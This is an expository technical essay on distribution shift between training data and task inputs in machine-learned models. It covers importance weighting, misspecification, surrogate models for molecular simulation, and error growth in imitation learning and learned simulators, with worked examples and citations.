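# Training data versus task inputs: distribution mismatch in learned models and how to reweight training toward the task

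## How does the data a model is trained on differ from the inputs it is used on?

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the model's outputs come close to the correct outputs on a collection of example inputs. People then use the model on other inputs, which often come from a different source than the examples, although textbook theory assumes the source is the same. For example, a firm might train a speech recogniser on clean studio recordings, while its customers talk to it in moving cars. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, or distribution mismatch. It does the most harm when the model cannot be accurate on all inputs, because the training examples then determine which inputs it is accurate on.

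The *sampling measure* is the probability distribution from which the training inputs are drawn. The *task distribution* is the distribution of inputs the trained model receives while performing its task. The *support* of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Yin and Li (2025), in *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing*, apply these terms to *surrogate models*, which are now common in physics, chemistry and engineering. A surrogate model is a learned model that another program calls in place of a function that is unknown or takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

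### Two averages of the same error

Write $f^*$ for the true function, $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\rho$ for the sampling measure. The error at a single input $x$, which the field calls the loss, is often the squared difference between the model's output and the true one. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss under the sampling measure as small as possible:

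$$R_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\|f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)\|^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}$ means an average over inputs drawn from $\rho$, and an average loss of this sort is a *risk*. Nobody can average over every possible input, so in practice training minimises the average over the examples at hand, which approaches $R_\rho$ as their number grows. The user cares about another risk, in which the task distribution $\nu$ takes the place of $\rho$:

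$$R_\nu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\,\|f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)\|^2$$

Both formulas use the same model, with the same error at every point, and differ only in how often each input occurs. Suppose 90% of the training inputs fall in a region A, where the model's squared error is 1, and 10% in a region B, where it is 9. The risk under the sampling measure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If the task splits its inputs evenly between the regions, the risk on the task is 5. In the terminology of *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), the training average is a biased estimator of the risk under the test distribution. More examples from the same source reduce the estimator's variance but not its bias.

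The link between the two risks is the *density ratio*, $w(x) = \nu(x)/\rho(x)$, which measures how much likelier an input is under the task distribution than under the sampling measure. Multiplying and dividing by $\rho(x)$ inside the average gives

$$R_\nu(\theta) = \int \nu(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\,dx = \int \rho(x)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\rho(x)}\,\ell_\theta(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,[\,w(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\,]$$

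where $\ell_\theta(x)$ is short for the loss at $x$. In the example the ratio is 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, in region A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in region B. The weighted training average is therefore 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 9, which comes to 5 as it should. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this identity to a paper that the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. It is the basis of *importance weighting*, the practice of multiplying each training example's loss by its density ratio.

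The ratio is defined only where its denominator, $\rho(x)$, is above zero. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore assumes that the support of the target distribution lies inside the support of the source. If the task includes inputs that the sampling measure never produces, reweighting the old examples cannot measure the error at those inputs.

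A model has errors for two different reasons. One is *sampling noise*, the random error that comes from having finitely many examples or noisy labels (a label is the output recorded as correct for an example). This error shrinks as the amount of data grows. The other is *misspecification*, which means the family of functions that training can choose from does not contain the true one, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Some error then remains however much data there is.

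Whether a mismatch matters in the long run depends on whether the model family contains $f^*$. Yin and Li point out that if it does, and the sampling measure covers the whole input space, the exact minimiser of the training risk is $f^*$ itself. Because $f^*$ has no error under any task distribution, the mismatch does no harm in the limit, although getting there may take a great deal of data. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), Shimodaira showed that when the family does not contain $f^*$ (the misspecified case), the density ratio is the best weight as the number of examples goes to infinity.

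### What can change between training and use

So far we have assumed that the inputs change but the correct output for each input does not. This is called *covariate shift* ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). For example, suppose a program that reads handwritten digits on envelopes was trained on adults' handwriting and now has to sort children's letters. The children's digits are wobblier, but the correct output for a wobbly 7 is still 7.

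*Label shift* is a change in how common each output is, while the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. For example, influenza produces the same symptoms in January and July, but more people have it in January, so a doctor who sees a patient with a cough and a fever should suspect it more strongly then. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026), which calls label shift "target shift", shows that the density ratio, and therefore the right weight for an example, depends only on the output. It equals the output's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training.

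The correct output for the same input can also change, which is usually called *concept shift*. For example, a flat with the same floor area on the same street sells for a different price ten years later. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of models that predict the course of an illness, gives two medical causes. Centres may have different standards of care, so that similar patients fare differently, or groups of patients may differ in something the records leave out, such as a genetic alteration. In the second case, the missing information turns a population change that would otherwise count as covariate shift into concept shift. Under concept shift, the old examples can carry the wrong answers for the new setting, and weighting them by how common their inputs are doesn't correct those answers.

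Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change, and correcting for the wrong kind can do damage. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that applying label-shift methods when the real cause is covariate shift may badly degrade a model's calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tests a classifier of breast-tissue slides at an outside hospital and checks the candidate explanations one at a time. To look for covariate shift, it trains a second classifier to use image features to tell the two sources of slides apart. It also re-estimates how common each diagnosis is at the hospital and reweights the original cases to match the hospital's mix.

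In scientific computing, the type of mismatch is usually easier to identify. The true function is a law of physics or the output of a fixed numerical method, and it does not change when the model is used on a new molecule, so a mismatch there is covariate shift.

### Task distributions that depend on the model

Hospital admissions are also an example of a task distribution that is fixed before training. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), researchers trained a model on admissions at one hospital and evaluated it at others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, another had older patients, and a hospital close to the average served as the no-shift benchmark. The choice of model doesn't affect which patients arrive, so developers can collect records at the new hospital before training and use them to estimate the task distribution, even without knowing those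 patients' outcomes.

A simulator that runs on its own predictions is another matter. Yin and Li train a small neural network on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions that serve as a standard test case. The network learns to advance the state of the system by one short step, 0.01 units of time. To predict a longer trajectory, a program gives the network a starting state $x_0$, takes the output and feeds it back in, for up to 100 steps. The inputs that the network receives are

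$$x_0,\quad f_\theta(x_0),\quad f_\theta(f_\theta(x_0)),\quad \dots$$

Yin and Li call this list the *algorithm support*: the finite list of inputs at which the task's algorithm queries the model in one run. Only its first entry is independent of the model. Any change to the parameters moves all the others, so the task distribution needs a subscript of its own, $\nu_\theta$, and the task risk becomes

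$$R_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu_\theta}\,\|f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)\|^2$$

The parameters now appear in both the error and the distribution over which the error is averaged. We can't sample from $\nu_\theta$ until we have a model to produce it, and samples from an earlier model follow that model's distribution, not the current one's.

The same thing happens outside forecasting. In another of Yin and Li's experiments, a program uses a learned model of a pendulum on a cart to choose how to push the cart. The pushes depend on the model's predictions and determine which states the pendulum passes through.

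### Why the data come from somewhere else

People collect data on situations that are common, or that are cheap or safe to record. A carmaker can record as much uneventful motorway driving as it likes but very few near-collisions, where a driving system most needs to be right. This mismatch is systematic, because a surrogate model is most useful where answers are scarce, and training examples are scarce there too.

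Molecular simulation is a case where this pattern can be calculated. To follow a set of atoms, a simulation needs an *interatomic potential*, a function that takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them. Chemists usually get reference values from density functional theory, an approximate method of quantum mechanics that is too slow for long simulations, and then train a surrogate model on those values. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, give two examples of how many reference calculations this can take. One training protocol needed 1,400 reference points to capture four low-energy shapes of glycine, a very small molecule. Eight crystal structures of aluminium took 6,300 calculations, each on more than 100 atoms. Because training can take so many slow calculations, the choice of which configurations to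 calculate matters a good deal.

Left alone, atoms stay near a low-energy arrangement called a minimum. A chemical reaction carries them from one minimum to another over an energy barrier, and the highest point on the easiest route is the *transition state*. Its height above the starting point governs the reaction's speed, so a chemist predicting that speed needs an accurate energy there. Simulations seldom sample the transition state, because at temperature $T$ (measured in units of energy) the probability density of a configuration with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. In a model landscape that Yin and Li use, the lower minimum has energy 0.05 and the transition state about 0.63. At a temperature of 0.1, the density at the transition state is $e^{-5.8}$ times that at the minimum, or about one part in 330. Running the simulation ten times as long yields roughly ten times as many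 samples of each but doesn't change their ratio.

Many real barriers are much higher. *Transition1x* (Schreiner, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reaction with a barrier of 3.6 electronvolts (eV). That is about 140 times the thermal energy at room temperature, so an ordinary simulation would never cross it.

Schreiner and colleagues measured how this affects a surrogate. They trained one neural network on ANI1x, a widely used collection of about 5 million configurations made by disturbing molecules around their minima. They trained another of the same kind on Transition1x, their own collection of 9.6 million configurations on and around reaction paths. The test molecules had chemical formulas absent from the training data.

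| Training data | Mean error on ANI1x test set | Mean error at transition states |
|---|---|---|
| ANI1x | 0.023 eV | 0.495 eV |
| Transition1x | 0.226 eV | 0.075 eV |

Chemists usually want errors below about 0.043 eV, which keeps a predicted reaction rate at room temperature within a factor of roughly five. The ANI1x network's error is well below that on its own test set but more than twenty times larger at transition states. Rates depend exponentially on the barrier, so an uncancelled error of half an electronvolt would make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of around two hundred million. The table also shows that the network trained on reaction paths does worse than the ANI1x network on the disturbed molecules of the ANI1x test set. On a third collection, of molecules at or very close to their minima, the reaction-path network does better, with a mean error of 0.074 eV against 0.124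 eV for the ANI1x network. Besides sampling different regions, the collections differ in size and in the molecules they contain, but neither of these other differences looks large enough to explain why the networks swap places between the two columns of the table.

Much of the imbalance arises because some data is easier to collect. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined three potentials meant to cover the whole periodic table. The training data came mostly from calculations that let a crystal settle into its nearest energy minimum, so nearly every configuration was close to one. They then computed the energy along 470 routes by which a magnesium ion can move through a solid. All three potentials tended to underestimate the energy barriers, with mean errors between 0.30 and 0.49 eV.

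Data sets built for chemical reactions can also fail to cover the arrangements of atoms that occur in a simulation. Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *A System-Independent Metadynamics Strategy for Reactive Training Data* that most of these data sets start from a guess at a reaction and relax it towards the path of lowest energy, whereas moving atoms stray from that path. Their best evidence comes from the burning of hydrogen, which is a small enough system that chemists could list all 19 reaction channels and sample around the lowest-energy path of each. The resulting potential still failed in direct simulations below 500 kelvin, because the simulated atoms left the region that the training data covered. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the gap is "methodological, not a question of dataset size".

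## Why can the mismatch cause large errors with unlimited, noise-free data?

More data from the same source shrinks only one part of a model's error. To separate the parts, take a task distribution $\nu$ that stays fixed, and compare three settings of the parameters. Training on $n$ examples produces $\hat\theta_n$. Training on unlimited examples with exact labels would produce $\theta_\rho$, which has the lowest risk under the sampling measure. The user would prefer $\theta_\nu$, which has the lowest risk on the task. The task risk of the trained model is then a sum:

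$$R_\nu(\hat\theta_n)=\underbrace{R_\nu(\theta_\nu)}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{R_\nu(\theta_\rho)-R_\nu(\theta_\nu)}_{\text{mismatch}}+\underbrace{R_\nu(\hat\theta_n)-R_\nu(\theta_\rho)}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

The sampling-noise term goes to zero as $n$ grows. The capacity term is the error that the best model in the family makes on the task. The mismatch term compares two models fitted with unlimited data, so collecting more examples does not change it. It is zero if the parameters that are best on average over the training inputs are also best on the task, and positive otherwise.

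If a model is misspecified, its best fit to the training distribution can differ from its best fit to the task distribution. An error adds least to the average training loss where training inputs are rare, so minimising that loss tends to leave the error there. If the task draws its inputs from those same regions, the model is least accurate where the user needs it.

### A straight line fitted to a bent function

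Yin and Li give an example in which the capacity term is zero and the model still fails. The true function is $f^*(x)=-a|x|$ with $a>0$, whose graph is two straight pieces that meet in a corner at zero. The training inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the labels are exact, and the model family consists of all straight lines $\theta_0+\theta_1x$. No straight line has a corner, so the model is misspecified.

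The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of $x$ and $f^*(x)$ divided by the variance of $x$. Here the covariance is zero because the function decreases equally on both sides of zero, so the best line is flat. Its height is the average of $-a|x|$ over the interval, which is $-a/2$. So with unlimited data, training returns the constant $-a/2$.

The task is to follow the differential equation $dx/dt=f(x)$ from the starting point $x=1$. A program does this with Euler's method, which moves forward in small time steps of length $\tau$:

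$$x_{j+1}=x_j+\tau f(x_j)$$

With the true function, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-a\tau$, so the trajectory shrinks towards zero and never becomes negative. All the inputs in the correct run lie between 0 and 1, where $-a|x|$ equals the straight line $-ax$. The model $f(x)=-ax$ therefore solves the task exactly, and belongs to the family of models searched during training.

Setting $a=1$ in Yin and Li's formulas for general $a$ gives the mean squared errors below for the two halves of the training interval. These figures do not appear in their paper.

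| Model | Inputs below 0 | Inputs above 0 | All training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, −1/2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Line, −x | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

On the training average the line looks eight times worse than the constant. A developer who compared the two on held-out data from the same source would pick the constant, and a bigger held-out set would only make the choice look safer. With a time step of 0.1, the two models give these positions:

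| Euler steps | True function | Line, −x | Constant, −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.042 | −0.5 |

The constant model moves at the same speed wherever it is, so it passes straight through zero, which the true system never reaches.

The best fit also changes with the sampling measure. Suppose a share $q$ of the training inputs is negative, spread evenly over their half, and the rest are positive. The constant's training risk stays at 1/12 for every $q$, while the risk of the line $-x$ is $4q/3$, so the line has lower risk only when $q$ is below 1/16. Even then it is not quite the best fit, because the few negative inputs, where its error is large, still affect the average. If 10% of the inputs are negative, the best line is about $-0.35-0.38x$, and 30 steps with it end at −0.31, which is closer to the truth than −0.5 but still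 has the wrong sign.

The example is artificial, but the same effect appears in Yin and Li's experiment with the pendulum on a cart. In one version, they fitted polynomials to the pendulum's angular acceleration, using 100,000 examples with exact labels. The true formula contains a sine, a cosine and a friction term that jumps when the pendulum changes direction, so no polynomial equals it. They got almost the same polynomial from each of 20 random draws of the data, which suggests that sampling noise was close to zero. Yet giving extra weight in training to the states that the task passes through made control of the cart more accurate at every polynomial degree they tried.

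### When the family contains the true function

A model is *well specified* if its family contains the true function. Statisticians have studied this case mostly for *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. If the outputs have bell-shaped noise of a fixed size, maximum likelihood is the same as minimising the average squared error.

Shimodaira's paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), considers versions of maximum likelihood that weight each example according to its input. With a well-specified model and a large sample, equal weights are best, because the same true parameters hold at every input and down-weighting an example discards some of the evidence about them. With a misspecified model, the best weight in the large-sample limit is the density ratio. For samples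 of moderate size, Shimodaira found that the best weighting lies between equal weights and the density ratio, and proposed choosing it by minimising an estimate of the expected loss.

That left open how much data "large" means, and whether some cleverer method, outside the class of weighted likelihoods, could beat equal weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer both questions for models with a fixed number of parameters $d$. They measure the *excess risk*, which is the model's task risk minus the lowest task risk in the family. Once the number of training examples $n$ passes a certain threshold, ordinary maximum likelihood satisfies

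$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the failure probability one is willing to accept. The symbols $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ stand for two $d\times d$ matrices of *Fisher information*, which records how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. $\mathcal I_S$ averages this over the source of the training data, $\mathcal I_T$ over the task, or target. If the loss rises steeply on the training inputs, the data pin the parameters down tightly, so the inverse $\mathcal I_S^{-1}$ measures the uncertainty that remains in them. $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much a given error in the parameters hurts on the task. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it adds up remaining uncertainty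 times consequence over all the directions in which the parameters can be wrong. When the source and the task have the same distribution, the product of the matrices is the identity, its trace is $d$, and the bound reduces to the familiar rate of $d/n$ (times the logarithm).

In linear regression, suppose the training inputs have mean zero and variance one in each of $d$ coordinates, while the task's inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For squared error, the information matrix is the average of $xx^\top$, so $\mathcal I_S=I$ (the identity matrix) and $\mathcal I_T=\alpha\alpha^\top+\sigma^2I$. The trace is therefore $\|\alpha\|^2+\sigma^2d$. With ten coordinates, $\sigma=1$ and a task centred ten units from the training data, the trace is 110, compared with 10 without the shift, so the same bound on the error requires eleven times as many examples. This is because the error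 caused by a slightly wrong slope grows with distance from the training data.

Ge and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there are true parameters for which the expected excess risk is at least $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/50n$. So no method, including importance weighting, improves on plain maximum likelihood in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When the model is well specified, their upper bound for importance weighting is never smaller than their bound for plain maximum likelihood, and it also requires the density ratio to be bounded.

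It is less clear how far these results apply to modern neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are so flexible that they are approximately well specified, which would make their theorem relevant to most current practice. But the theorem assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that the information matrix is invertible. They avoid the single-minimum condition in one example, a model where $\beta$ and $-\beta$ fit the data equally well. Neural networks usually have many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, and some of these may give different predictions on inputs outside that data. Ge and colleagues leave covariate shift without these assumptions to future work.

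### When the family does not contain it

For the misspecified case, Ge and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample than the bent line. The true output is $x^2$ plus a little noise, and the model is a straight line through the origin, $y=\beta x$. Training inputs cluster around −10 and the task's inputs around +10, both with variance one. The best slope for a given distribution is the average of $x^3$ divided by the average of $x^2$, which is about −10.2 for the training inputs and +10.2 for the task. As the training data grow, the unweighted fit converges to the slope of −10.2, so its prediction at $x=10$ approaches −102, while the true value is 100.

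Ge and colleagues show that the weighted fit converges to the right slope, but no realistic sample would come close to it. For these two distributions the weight is $e^{20x}$, so an example one tenth of a unit further right gets more than seven times the weight. Among a million training inputs the largest would be somewhere near −5, and the weighted fit would depend almost entirely on that one example. Its slope would be about −5, which still has the wrong sign. The counterexample shows that unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer, but it is rather weak evidence for weighting. Ge and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee for weighted likelihood doesn't apply to it either, because the density ratio has no upper limit. They show that weighting is optimal only for a specially constructed misspecified problem.

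*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* extends the analysis to *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the output for a new input by combining its similarities to all the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. A penalty discourages needlessly complicated fits. The method is useful for theory because the choice of kernel sets the model family. A linear kernel gives linear functions, while a Gaussian kernel gives a family that can approximate practically any function as closely as desired.

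The *projection* of the true function onto the family is the member of the family with the smallest average squared distance from it. The average depends on the input distribution, so the training inputs and the task's inputs generally give different projections. In the bent-line example, these are the constant $-a/2$ and the line $-ax$, respectively. The main result is that, as data accumulate, unweighted kernel ridge regression converges to the projection for the training inputs, while weighting by the density ratio makes it converge to the projection for the task. If the family contains the true function, both projections equal that function, and every reasonable weighting converges to it. This explains why several earlier papers found no need for weights in flexible models, since most of them assumed that the model was well-specified, meaning that the family contained the true function.

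The result assumes that the family has a member closest to the true function. For a Gaussian kernel, such a member exists only if the true function already belongs to the family. Otherwise, there is always a closer but more complicated approximation. The misspecified part of the theorem therefore covers less flexible kernels: linear and polynomial ones, approximations built from a fixed number of random features, and the kernels that correspond to neural networks of finite width. For *over-parameterised* models, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, the paper's explanation is that extra capacity brings the misspecified case close to the well-specified one.

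### When the mismatch does no harm

Ge and colleagues tell practitioners not to reach for importance weighting by default, while the kernel paper concludes that even flexible models may need it. Their theorems do not contradict each other. The disagreement is over how often real models are close enough to well specified, and "close enough" depends on the mismatch. Because the task risk is the training risk with each error multiplied by the density ratio, it can never exceed the training risk times the largest density ratio, $w_{\max}$:

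$$R_\nu(\theta)\;\le\;w_{\max}\,R_\rho(\theta)$$

If no input is more than 100 times likelier on the task than in training, a model with a training risk of 0.001 has a task risk of at most 0.1. A bigger model that brings the training risk down to 0.00001 has a task risk of at most 0.001. Extra capacity makes the mismatch less dangerous in this way, without the model ever being exactly right, but a larger density ratio requires a smaller leftover error. (The risk here is the average over the whole sampling measure. A low error on the training examples alone doesn't guarantee it.)

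Yin and Li's experiments are consistent with this explanation. When they used small neural networks in the pendulum problem, the advantage of task-weighted training over plain training was largest for the narrowest networks and shrank as they widened the hidden layer from 8 neurons to 32. In the Lorenz problem, they kept the network the same and varied the share of training inputs near the correct trajectory from 0 to 99%. At 99%, the two distributions nearly coincided, and weighting gave no significant improvement.

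Even with the true function in the family, the mismatch is harmless only if the training inputs cover the task's inputs and there is enough data. A better family for the bent-line problem is $f(x)=c|x|+bx$, which allows a separate slope on each side of zero and contains the true function $-|x|$ at $c=-1$, $b=0$. If 99% of the training inputs are positive and 1% negative, the exact minimiser is still the true function, because two exact examples, one from each side, are enough to determine both slopes. But if all the inputs are positive, the data determine only that $c+b=-1$. The line $-x$ then fits every example, and so do infinitely many other functions that differ on negative inputs. Even unlimited noise-free data can't distinguish them. The density ratio is infinite on the missing side, so the bound above doesn't limit the error there.

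### Exact labels, but too few in the wrong place

In scientific computing, the data set is usually finite and its labels are exact. If the model family is rigid and correct, like the two-slope one, a handful of examples are enough to fit it accurately everywhere. A flexible family has to learn each region mostly from nearby examples, and a rarely sampled region has few of them.

Suppose a model learns a smooth curve by joining exact values with straight segments. Between two neighbouring points a distance $h$ apart, the error is at most $h^2/8$ times the curve's largest second derivative. In Yin and Li's energy landscape, the density is 330 times higher at the lower minimum than at the transition state. On a one-dimensional curve, this would make the gaps at the transition state 330 times wider and the error bound about 100,000 times larger. Their landscape has three coordinates, so the gaps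 are only about seven times wider and the bound about 50 times larger. Doubling the data shrinks the errors in both regions by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Yin and Li write that more data from the same sampling measure will not fix the large errors near transition states. This is too pessimistic for a flexible family that contains the true function, because the error at the transition state does shrink with more data, though it stays much larger than the error at the minimum. But it is right for a model of limited capacity, such as the small network in their experiment, which has 32 hidden neurons. They add that a moderate number of new examples near the reaction path may not fix such a model either. As long as examples near the minima dominate the average, the fit with the lowest training risk can still be poor along the path.

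## What happens when the model's own outputs decide its next inputs?

When a model's outputs determine its later inputs, an error at one step changes what the model has to predict at the next. Suppose a simulator starts from a state that its training data cover well, and its first output is slightly wrong. The simulator takes that output as its next input, so the error carries over. Even a perfect model would then continue from the wrong state, and in an unstable system the gap from the correct trajectory would grow. The learned model also tends to be less accurate on the second input, because that input is a little further from the training examples. The second output is therefore further off than the first, and the third input is further still from the training data.

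A controller's output is an action, such as the thrust of a motor, which physics turns into the next state. *Initial Value Problem Enhanced Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that learn to reproduce optimal controls for tasks such as landing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). The training states all lie on optimal paths. At the start of a flight, the network receives states from the same distribution as in training, but as its errors accumulate, the states it reaches become less like the training states. Such a network can do badly at the task even when its error is small on both the training and test data, because the test states also come from optimal paths.

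The problem is best known from *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to copy an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records what the expert did in each state and fits a model to those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so her recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. If a model trained on them lets the car drift towards the edge, it has had hardly any examples of how to steer back.

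### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps in a run, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert it copies, and this bound grows with the square of the horizon. A short argument gives a bound of this form for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state.

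Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy picks the wrong action at step $t$, measured on the states that the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the run. Until its first mistake, the cloned policy passes through the same states as the expert would, so these error rates apply to it. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the policy may be in states that the data never covered, and the safe assumption is that each of the $H-t+1$ steps from the mistake onwards costs the maximum. Adding up over all the places where the first mistake could occur gives

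$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon$$

The survey *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) states the bound the same way. One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps a mistake can spoil.

How much the second factor matters depends on whether the policy can recover. Take an error rate of 0.1% per step over 100 steps. If the policy recovers after every mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the chance that step $t$ is wrong is $1-0.999^t$, and these chances add up to about 4.9. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

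| Steps in the run | Wrong steps if it always recovers | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the value in the last column by almost 90. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by only 75, because by then most runs contain a mistake and the number of wrong steps can't exceed the length of the run. Individual runs also differ widely from these averages. In the 100-step case, about 90% of runs contain no mistakes, and the others get about half their steps wrong on average.

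An error rate on the expert's data does not distinguish the two columns, because it doesn't measure what the policy does after a mistake. One remedy is to train on the states the learner reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011).

### Error growth along a simulated trajectory

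In imitation learning, a spoiled step can add at most 1 to the total loss. The error in a simulated position has no such limit, so the corresponding bound for simulators grows faster. Yin and Li derive this bound for Euler's method with time step $\tau$. Let $s_j$ be the $j$-th point of the trajectory computed with the model, and let $s_j^*$ be the $j$-th point computed with the true function from the same start. Let $M$ be the model's largest error at the points on its own trajectory. Let $C$ be a constant such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the true function's output by at most $Cd$.

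In one step, the gap between the trajectories changes for two reasons. The model's error moves the point by at most $\tau M$. The true function also has a different value at $s_j$ than at $s_j^*$, which adds at most $\tau C$ times the existing gap. Hence

$$\|s_{j+1}-s_{j+1}^*\|\;\le\;(1+\tau C)\,\|s_j-s_j^*\|+\tau M$$

The gap starts at zero when $j=1$. Applying the inequality $j-1$ times and summing the geometric series gives Yin and Li's bound:

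$$\|s_j-s_j^*\|\;\le\;\frac{(1+\tau C)^{\,j-1}-1}{C}\;M$$

With a time step of 0.01 and $C=1$, the multiplier on $M$ is 1.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. With $C=10$, it is near 1,400 after 100 steps. Shorter time steps do not help much, because it takes more of them to cover the same time.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes the true system pushes nearby trajectories apart as fast as $C$ allows, whereas many systems pull them together. In the bent-line problem, the constant model is off by 0.15 after ten steps, while the bound is 0.8. For a chaotic system like Lorenz's, though, we should expect the error to grow exponentially, at least until it is as large as the system's whole range of motion.

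The bound uses the largest error on the visited points, rather than the average, because a single bad prediction can make the rest of the trajectory wrong. A model with an error of 1 at one of a thousand visited states and none at the others has an average error of only 0.001. Yin and Li extend the result to any algorithm whose queries and final answer change at a limited rate when the model's outputs change. The error in the algorithm's answer is then at most a constant times the largest model error on the algorithm support. They leave the constant unspecified, and the Euler case shows that it can be very large.

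The two bounds also use errors measured on different states. Ross and Bagnell's $\varepsilon$ is an error rate on the expert's states, which the developer can estimate from held-out demonstrations. Yin and Li's $M$ is an error on the model's own states, where the developer usually has no correct outputs to compare with. If the multiplier is modest, a small $M$ ensures an accurate trajectory, but the developer can't infer that $M$ is small from a small training loss.

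### Simulations with one learned part

Engineers often know most of the equations they want to simulate and replace only one part with a learned model. For example, a common way to simulate an incompressible fluid updates the velocity with a simple formula and then solves a large system of equations for the pressure. The pressure takes up most of the computing time, so it is the part worth replacing. Zhao and Li (2024), in *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Machine Learning-Augmented Hybrid Simulation*, analyse simulations of this kind. Write $u_k$ for the correct state at step $k$, $\hat u_k$ for the simulated state, $\phi$ for the true version of the learned part, $\phi_\theta$ for the model and $L$ for the known update rule. After one more step of length $\Delta t$, the error is

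$$\hat u_{k+1}-u_{k+1}=(\hat u_k-u_k)+\Delta t\,\big[L(u_k,\phi_\theta(u_k))-L(u_k,\phi(u_k))\big]+\Delta t\,\big[L(\hat u_k,\phi_\theta(\hat u_k))-L(u_k,\phi_\theta(u_k))\big]$$

The term in round brackets is the error carried over from before. The first square bracket is the effect of the model's error at the correct state, which an ordinary test on held-out data measures. The second square bracket is the effect of evaluating everything at the simulated state instead of the correct one. This effect can grow exponentially, and testing on held-out data provides little information about it.

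To find out which source of error matters more, Zhao and Li simulated a chemical reaction in which two substances spread out and form patterns. They trained a network to predict the reaction term with an error of about $10^{-4}$, then ran a second simulation using the exact formula plus random noise of the same size. The noisy simulation stayed much closer to the truth than the one using the network. Zhao and Li conclude that the size of the model's error on the training distribution is not the main cause of the failure.

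This comparison is good evidence that test error alone predicts little about a long simulation. It is weaker evidence that distribution shift explains the rest, because the noise differs from the network's error in two ways. The noise stays the same size wherever the simulation goes, and it is independent from step to step, so much of it averages out. A network's error tends to repeat in the same direction at similar states, so it would accumulate faster even without any shift.

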